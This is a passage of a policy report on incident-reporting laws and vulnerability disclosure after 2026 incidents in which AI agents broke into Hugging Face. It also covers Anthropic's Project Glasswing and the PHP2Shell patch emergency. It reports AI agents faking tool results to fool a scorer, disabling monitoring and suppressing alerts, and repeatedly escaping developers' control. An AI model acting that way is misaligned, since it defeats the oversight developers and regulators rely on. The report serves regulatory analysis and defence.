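| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
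| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it, to the AI Office | The same harms, plus a "serious cybersecurity breach" | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14, since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices, to a national response team and the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA | An "actively exploited vulnerability", or a "severe incident" affecting the product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is higher, but the article on fines applies only from December 2027 |

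### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face its penalties. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

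The break-in at Hugging Face probably does not meet most of these triggers. It caused no known injuries, and there is no public sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The fourth trigger, however, requires no harm. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this trigger and describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have happened.

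The exception may not cover the tool results that OpenAI's agents faked in July, because those tests were meant to elicit exploits, not deception. But lawyers could dispute whether fooling an automated scorer counts as subverting the developer's monitoring. A later discovery fits the trigger better. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), California's attorney general says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

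A developer that isn't sure whether an incident qualifies should file a report anyway. The form requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

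New York's law will require faster reporting than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Governor Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they bring the law into line with California's and let the Department of Financial Services write and enforce rules. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description of the deal between the governor and lawmakers under which the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A slow internal review could therefore delay the report by weeks, unless the department's rules prevent it. The law covers models developed or operated in New York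 and exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois has since passed a third state law, the first to require outside safety auditors (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

### The EU's two regimes

The AI Act sets no number of days for reporting an incident with a general-purpose model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, does set deadlines. The shortest are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code allows ten days after a death and fifteen after other serious harm. Developers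 must report once they reasonably suspect that their model was responsible, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for the two-day limit.

The category of cybersecurity breaches matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a break-in at another company is not reportable unless it seriously harms property or causes another listed harm. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, but Meta declined.

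Developers also need to use the right reporting form. The Commission published one for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* warns that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reporting covers only Article 73, which sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring.

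The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the software that a model attacks. If a model gets into a company through an unknown flaw in a mail server, the mail server's maker has to report the flaw. The model's developer has to report only if its own product is at fault, for example because of a flaw in the sandbox of a desktop programming assistant. The Act generally does not cover services that run entirely on the web.

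The EU Cyber Resilience Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. The drafters presumably had people in mind. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer to cheat on a benchmark may not be a malicious actor, and its developer didn't intend the attack. But the break-in puts the software's other users at the same risk as an attack by a person would, so the software's manufacturer should report it without waiting for a court to interpret the term.

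### A break-in discovered on 20 July

Suppose a developer learns on 20 July that its model has broken into another company through an unknown flaw in someone else's software, and the software's maker finds out the same day. The table gives the reporting deadlines under the rules in force or already enacted in December 2026. Two of the four sets of rules did not yet apply in July 2026, so their deadlines would apply only to a similar break-in in July 2027.

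| Rules | Report due | Applied in July 2026? | Applies to a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 4 August, if the event meets one of the four triggers; 21 July if lives are at imminent risk | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act | 23 July, if the developer determines on 20 July that the event qualifies | No | Probably, if it develops or operates the model in New York |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | 25 July; 22 July if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | Yes, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August | Disputed |
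| Cyber Resilience Act | 21 July for the maker's warning and 23 July for its fuller notice; final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available | No | Yes, because the duty depends on the flawed software |

The dates depend on when the developer learned of the break-in, which could be disputed. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, but its staff had seen agents doing things they shouldn't since late May. Under SB 53, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. If a model's deception is the only reason a report is required, the period starts when the developer discovers the deception, which could be weeks after it learns of the break-in. The EU's standard of reasonable suspicion leaves less room for delay.

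SB 53 clearly covers internal models. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it, and the incident form includes a question about internal use.

The EU position is harder to work out. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and a company could argue that this covers a cyber test on an unreleased model. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

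The exemption seems less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public when OpenAI disclosed the attack, than the unreleased model that ran most of the agents. For Anthropic's three incidents, the exemption may depend on whether each model had been released when it was tested. If a court accepted the exemption in full, the duty to report would be weakest for the newest models, which developers often test with their safeguards off.

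### Dangerous capabilities that have caused no harm

If a finder shows that the fictional Larch Code can discover a zero-day in a mail server, none of the deadlines in the first table apply. Even the mail server's maker would not have to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Act exempts flaws that are found through good-faith testing and that nobody has exploited.

SB 53's deception trigger comes closest, since it can apply before anyone is hurt, but it covers only one kind of behaviour. It also has an exception for evaluations, so a developer that finds deception through a test designed to reveal it doesn't have to report the result. Oddly, a developer that comes across the same behaviour by accident during ordinary work may have to report it within 15 days.

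Several slower duties do cover capabilities:

- **Internal use in California.** Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. A jump in hacking skill should appear there if the developer assesses it as such a risk.
- **Release in California.** Before or when they release a new frontier model, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.
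- **The EU's model reports.** Signatories of the Code give the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. They must update it if something seriously undermines their reasons for considering those risks acceptable, which a newly discovered capability might do.
- **Employees in California.** SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has happened. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

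The first three depend on the developer's own assessment, and none requires the developer to report a capability within days of discovering it. If summaries are due every three months, a finding made just after one summary could stay inside the company for almost three months. That is most of the four months that defenders can expect before an open-weight model catches up.

### Official action after the July incidents

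Nobody outside the company and the state government can easily check whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, because the act exempts these reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the reports, but the figures will be anonymised and combined.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July, so if it discovered the break-in on 20 July, it told the Commission well within the Code's five-day deadline. The officials did not say whether either company had also submitted the formal report.

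In the United States, 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general sent a letter to OpenAI. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, the states asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant records and not to punish staff for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. They also told it to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show it could run them safely. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, did not sign. The signatories suggested that OpenAI might have broken other state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws.

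California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, separately opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires the deaths or billion-dollar losses specified in SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published.

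Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those cases. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. But if the figure of 80 is right, a reporting threshold that few or none of those incidents clearly meet is too high to give the state a useful picture.

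The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was reviewing the replies.

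A company could argue that the Commission can't fine it for events in July, because the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. That argument would be much weaker if the company still hadn't corrected its risk assessment after that date.

### Proposals for faster reports and emergency shutdowns

OpenAI itself called for changes to SB 53 in August (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to cover more "loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like those in July. The agencies' November report proposes wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). A company that discovered a break-in on 20 July would have to report it by 22 July.

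The report also recommends authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* sets out how this authority would work. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

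These rules would be a clear improvement on the export-control directive that took Fable 5 offline, because that directive had no comparable standard of evidence. But the recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature passes them.

Three major proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so the government could intervene before an incident. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a dangerous capability before the company decided to report it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

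None of the three would override stronger state laws. A federal reporting rule could still save developers some duplicate work, because SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule at least as strict as its own.

### Whether compulsory reports encourage silence

A reporting duty that begins when a company "discovers" or "determines" something gives the company a reason not to investigate thoroughly. Staff who investigate an odd alert may trigger the duty and produce written evidence for a lawsuit, but if they close the alert as normal test behaviour, there may be nothing to report. Fear of these consequences could also make companies less willing to warn each other, as the Frontier Model Forum has argued.

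California's lawsuit makes this fear more reasonable. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a company research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that their lawyers should review such findings before publication. But California also criticizes OpenAI for a lack of transparency, so disclosing less might not have protected the company.

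SB 53 deals with only part of the problem. It keeps reports out of public records, which protects trade secrets and stops attackers from reading about unrepaired weaknesses. But the state can share reports with other agencies and the federal government, and nothing in the law prevents the attorney general from using a report against the developer. A company might reasonably fear a suit over its profits more than a fine of at most $1 million for failing to report. The EU's fines are harder to ignore, since 3% of turnover is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

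The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. New York tries to reduce the risk for developers whose models other people have altered. The governor's memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets such a developer state the limits of what it knows about the incident. This should help companies that release open weights, since they seldom have logs from the copies that others run.

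A direct duty to keep records works better than confidentiality, which does little to stop a company that expects trouble from writing less down. Signatories of the EU's Code must keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed records of their safety work for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission wants companies to collect this information before any incident, since logs can easily be lost or overwritten before anyone knows they matter.

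There is no good evidence yet on whether compulsory reporting has changed how much companies record or share, because the laws are too new and the reports are confidential. Legislators could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by counting the deadline from when a developer reasonably suspects an incident, as the EU's Code does, and by requiring developers to keep the logs of every test in which a model can run code. They could also bar prosecutors and plaintiffs from using a prompt report as evidence of fault, but let them prove the same facts from the logs. A developer would then gain little by not reporting, and an early, incomplete report would carry less risk.

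## Repairing the software that a model can attack

Fixing vulnerable software protects it from every copy of a model, including copies that no developer can switch off. But the incident laws don't require anyone to look for flaws in advance. This approach works only if defenders get a capable model early enough and can repair flaws nearly as fast as models find them, and so far repairs have been much slower.

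### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners received Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not release to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good.

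Anthropic itself also ran the model on open-source software. In May it reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. Few of the checked reports were false, but the model overrated about three in ten of the real flaws.

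The latest counts come from a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. They cover all the Claude models the company uses for this work.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 94% of the reviewed findings were real, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Maintainers have patched only about 12% of the reported flaws. The outside firms did not check 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

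In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the shortage of patches weird and objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the rest. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline.

Anthropic has since published dozens of CVE records. It also keeps a public ledger with a cryptographic hash of each finding, so outsiders can later check that nobody has changed the finding. The hashes don't show that the unpublished findings are real. Patches are better evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges, but they take a long time to appear.

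### From a finding to a public advisory

A flaw found by a model goes through roughly the same steps whichever company runs the model:

1. **Confirm it.** Somebody reproduces the flaw on a clean machine with the latest version of the software. For an early flaw in Firefox, Anthropic had one researcher do this in a separate virtual machine and two colleagues repeat it.
2. **Remove duplicates.** One programming mistake can cause crashes in many places, so it is best to group findings by their underlying cause. Other people may have found the flaw too. According to TokenFeed's *AI reverse engineers security patches into exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in April and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks.
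3. **Have a person check it.** A security engineer judges whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and how much damage would follow. A crash in code that never handles outside input may not matter.
4. **Contact the maintainer privately.** The report should say that a model found the flaw. A finder with many reports should first agree on a pace with the maintainer.
5. **Offer a fix.** Claude wrote a proposed patch for the Firefox flaw, and the reporting team tested it. The maintainer still has to make sure that a patch doesn't break anything else.
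6. **Start the clock.** The finder tells the maintainer when the embargo will end and what could change the date.
7. **Publish.** The maintainer releases the patch with an advisory, and the finder adds technical details later.

The first two steps take a model minutes, but people do most of the rest. While Anthropic's staff were validating and submitting that one Firefox flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked for everything in bulk, without individual checks, but few volunteer projects could handle reports sent that way.

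### Deadlines at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The three companies give software makers very different amounts of time to fix flaws. The table draws on Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and a post by Willis (2025) of Project Zero, the Google team that looks for security flaws.

| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
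|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | No fixed period | 90 days |
| Technical details | Usually 30 days after the patch | Usually once the maker agrees | 30 days after the patch, if the maker meets the deadline |
| What the public learns before the fix | A hash and severity ratings, but not the project | Nothing, by default | The maker, the product and the deadline, within about a week of the report |

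Under Anthropic's new policy, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the usual deadline is seven days, and the maintainer can ask for seven more. When a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium.

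OpenAI can publish a flaw without the software maker's consent if attackers are using it, or if the maker can't be reached or is unlikely to act. It can also publish to protect the public interest, which could cover almost anything. This flexibility helps with difficult repairs, but a maintainer can't plan around it, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is late.

Google Project Zero (2019) argues that deadlines are justified because attackers sometimes already know about a flaw and makers need an incentive to hurry. Google has kept its 90-day deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Announcing that a flaw exists, without describing it, puts pressure on the maker and lets companies that build on the product prepare for an update. The same approach would work for OpenAI without committing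 it to a deadline.

Some open-source groups have gone further than Anthropic. CPANSec, which handles security for a large library of Perl code, now plans to publish flaws after 14 days by default, though authors can ask for longer. It reasons that flaws AI can find are effectively public already. In August, GNOME, which makes a Linux desktop, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 because most maintainers who fix a flaw before the deadline do so in the first month. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), another maintainer objected that 30 days is too short when several reports arrive at once. GNOME's reason also doesn't account for flaws that nobody fixed before the deadline.

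### More reports than maintainers can handle

The number of reports has grown much faster than the number of people who can handle them. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability* (2026) quotes a count by the researcher Jerry Gamblin, who found that the first 100,000 CVE records took more than 18 years to publish and that the same number took 322 days in 2026.

Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report. But hiring more reviewers would mostly shift the backlog to the maintainers, who already have 4,458 unpatched reports from Anthropic alone. Helping maintainers write and test patches would do more good.

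OpenAI started Patch the Planet, its programme for repairing such software, in June with the security company Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that engineers check findings before maintainers see them, then help with patches and tests. In the first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects. These counts don't show how much of the work the maintainers accepted.

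### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The PHP programming language runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation, which maintains it, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. In 2024, while fixing problems from an outside audit, one of its developers noticed that PHP could mishandle data when it ran out of memory. Nobody knew of a way to exploit this. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and work stalled for months.

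@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) describes how it resumed. The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers showed that the old problem could let a stranger run code on a web server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The security company Wiz found another line of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI found more on 18 September. Calif had used an AI model, but a person decided where to look, according to a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

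Two teams reported the same cause on the same day, which suggests that a third could have found it too. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation was by then using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to check reports and exploits, though people made every decision and worked on every patch. They also had to deal with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports.

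The foundation planned to release patches on 22 October for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. In *PHP2Shell*, Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, reconstructs how the embargo failed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online, with an exaggerated severity score |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the coming patches and moves the release forward a day |
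| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working, then deletes it |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, publishes ready-to-run software containing the fixes |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

Chainguard had received the fixes in advance so that its customers could update at the agreed time. It published them more than six hours early, which let attackers compare the old and new software while most users had no patch, as the PHP Foundation complained in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). But the scanning had already begun, so Chainguard can't have caused it.

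Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but argued that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, which others dispute, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) mentions an attempted attack on 17 October, but that doesn't show that anyone broke in, and the foundation's director said she knew of no exploitation before the patch. Even if Lorenc was right, it would have been better to send the PHP team his evidence and ask it to release the patch to everyone at once. The team had said it would release early if it saw evidence of attacks, in a notice quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.

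### What attackers exploited

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to disconnect their systems if they couldn't patch them. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. The Australian government's cybersecurity site, which carried the official advice on the flaws, did the same.

The first confirmed successful attacks were against decoy servers run by a researcher, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. Attacks on real victims followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks from 30 October on Check Point's security gateways, in which intruders installed backdoors and destructive tools. Other attackers broke into Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. In one network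 affiliated with the US government, they then decrypted a stored password and tried passwords on every user account.

Three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. The attack was harder to carry out on live systems than in a demonstration. But the count of break-ins is probably too low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that one variant let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory without running any code, so it left no malicious program to find. Installing the patch doesn't cancel stolen passwords, so anyone whose server was exposed also needed to replace its credentials and end active sessions.

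Shutting down a website for a few hours was a reasonable precaution while nobody knew how easy the attack was. Once a patch was available, staying offline made sense only for operators who couldn't install it.

### Late updates and hurried ones

In mid-November, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to the scanning company Censys, cited in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). This may be an overestimate if Censys relied on version numbers, because suppliers often add a fix to an old version without changing its number. Still, Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supports. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) shows that the security team made minimal fixes to three of these old versions for people who build the software themselves. Everyone else had to upgrade or rely on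 a supplier.

Large hosting companies can solve much of this problem for their customers. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the company protected more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers. OVHcloud offered fifteen versions of PHP, eight of which had no official fix, so its engineers wrote one, and the site owners didn't have to do anything. Paying a few dozen such companies to maintain fixes for old versions would probably protect more sites than another public warning.

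Rushing repairs can also cause problems. OVHcloud warns that a program which exceeds its memory limit now stops immediately, without running its usual clean-up steps. A website that relied on those steps could lose data or leave a job half finished. Replacing every exposed password can also break programs that have the old one written into them. Administrators who skip testing risk causing the outage they are trying to prevent, so they should update a few less important machines first, watch them for an hour or two and keep a way to undo the update.

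They also need the energy to do it again. On 19 November PHP fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, though all required unusual configurations to exploit. A security company had used AI to find one of the critical flaws.

### Whether the head start is fair and long enough

Glasswing's partners make software that billions of people use, so giving them the model first protects many of those people. Releasing it to everyone would have given it to attackers at the same time as the partners. But Anthropic chose the partners, and some are its investors or customers. A hospital or small software company with its own code got no comparable chance to search that code for vulnerabilities.

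At first the partners also faced limits on sharing what they found. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic has relaxed these limits, and partners may now tell other companies, governments, open-source maintainers and the public. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says financial regulators had pressed for this in private. Sharing makes the arrangement much fairer because outsiders can benefit from a discovery without having the model, though it doesn't help them with flaws in software that only they use.

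Early access does not guarantee the partners' safety. Palo Alto Networks was a partner, and attackers still got into its firewalls through PHP, which the firewalls use for their administration pages.

The head start also looks too short. Open-weight models trail closed ones by perhaps four to seven months in cyber skill. Nearly seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported. Even if they did all of that work after the launch, they patched only about 90 a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take about four years. The pace may improve, and many of the remaining flaws may be minor. But a few more months of restricted access would not be enough time to clear the backlog unless many more people wrote patches.

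### Whether a 90-day embargo still makes sense

If an attacker has a 1% chance each day of finding an unpatched flaw, the chance of finding it is about 60% over 90 days and about 26% over 30 days. A shorter disclosure deadline therefore helps if it gets the flaw patched sooner. If it doesn't, the finder publishes the flaw before it is patched, and any attacker can learn of it.

Short deadlines can be hard to meet. PHP's team made its repair the top priority, but the work still took 71 days from the report of 11 August. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI reported further ways to attack, and a 14-day extension would have moved it only to 24 September. PHP would have needed the additional time that Anthropic's new policy allows for exceptionally complex repairs.

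Once a patch is public, keeping the flaw secret is much less useful, because models can quickly turn the patch into an exploit. The code change shows attackers where the flaw was, and even the change's title can reveal it. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that publicly labelling a change as a fix for a login flaw itself discloses the flaw. Anand gave a language model the changes in a security patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, and had a working exploit in 30 minutes. This is one demonstration on one patch, but it fits Anthropic's finding that a Mythos-class model can do the same for a month's worth of patches in an afternoon.

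Withholding the details for another 30 days therefore does little to stop a skilled attacker and makes attacks harder for defenders to recognise. It would be better to publish signs of an attack with the patch and hold back only the working exploit. Software makers can also announce the hour of a release in advance, as PHP did, so that administrators are ready to install it.

Ninety days is still a sensible outer limit for a repair as difficult as PHP's. For a critical flaw with a simple fix, 30 days is a better default. Neither limit works well when a single finder has thousands of reports outstanding. All the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 2 November will reach its current 90-day deadline by 31 January 2027. If most are still unpatched then, publishing them on schedule would give attackers a long list of targets. Anthropic should first publish the flaws that users can guard against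 without a patch, for example by turning off a feature, and have its own engineers work on the most dangerous of the rest.
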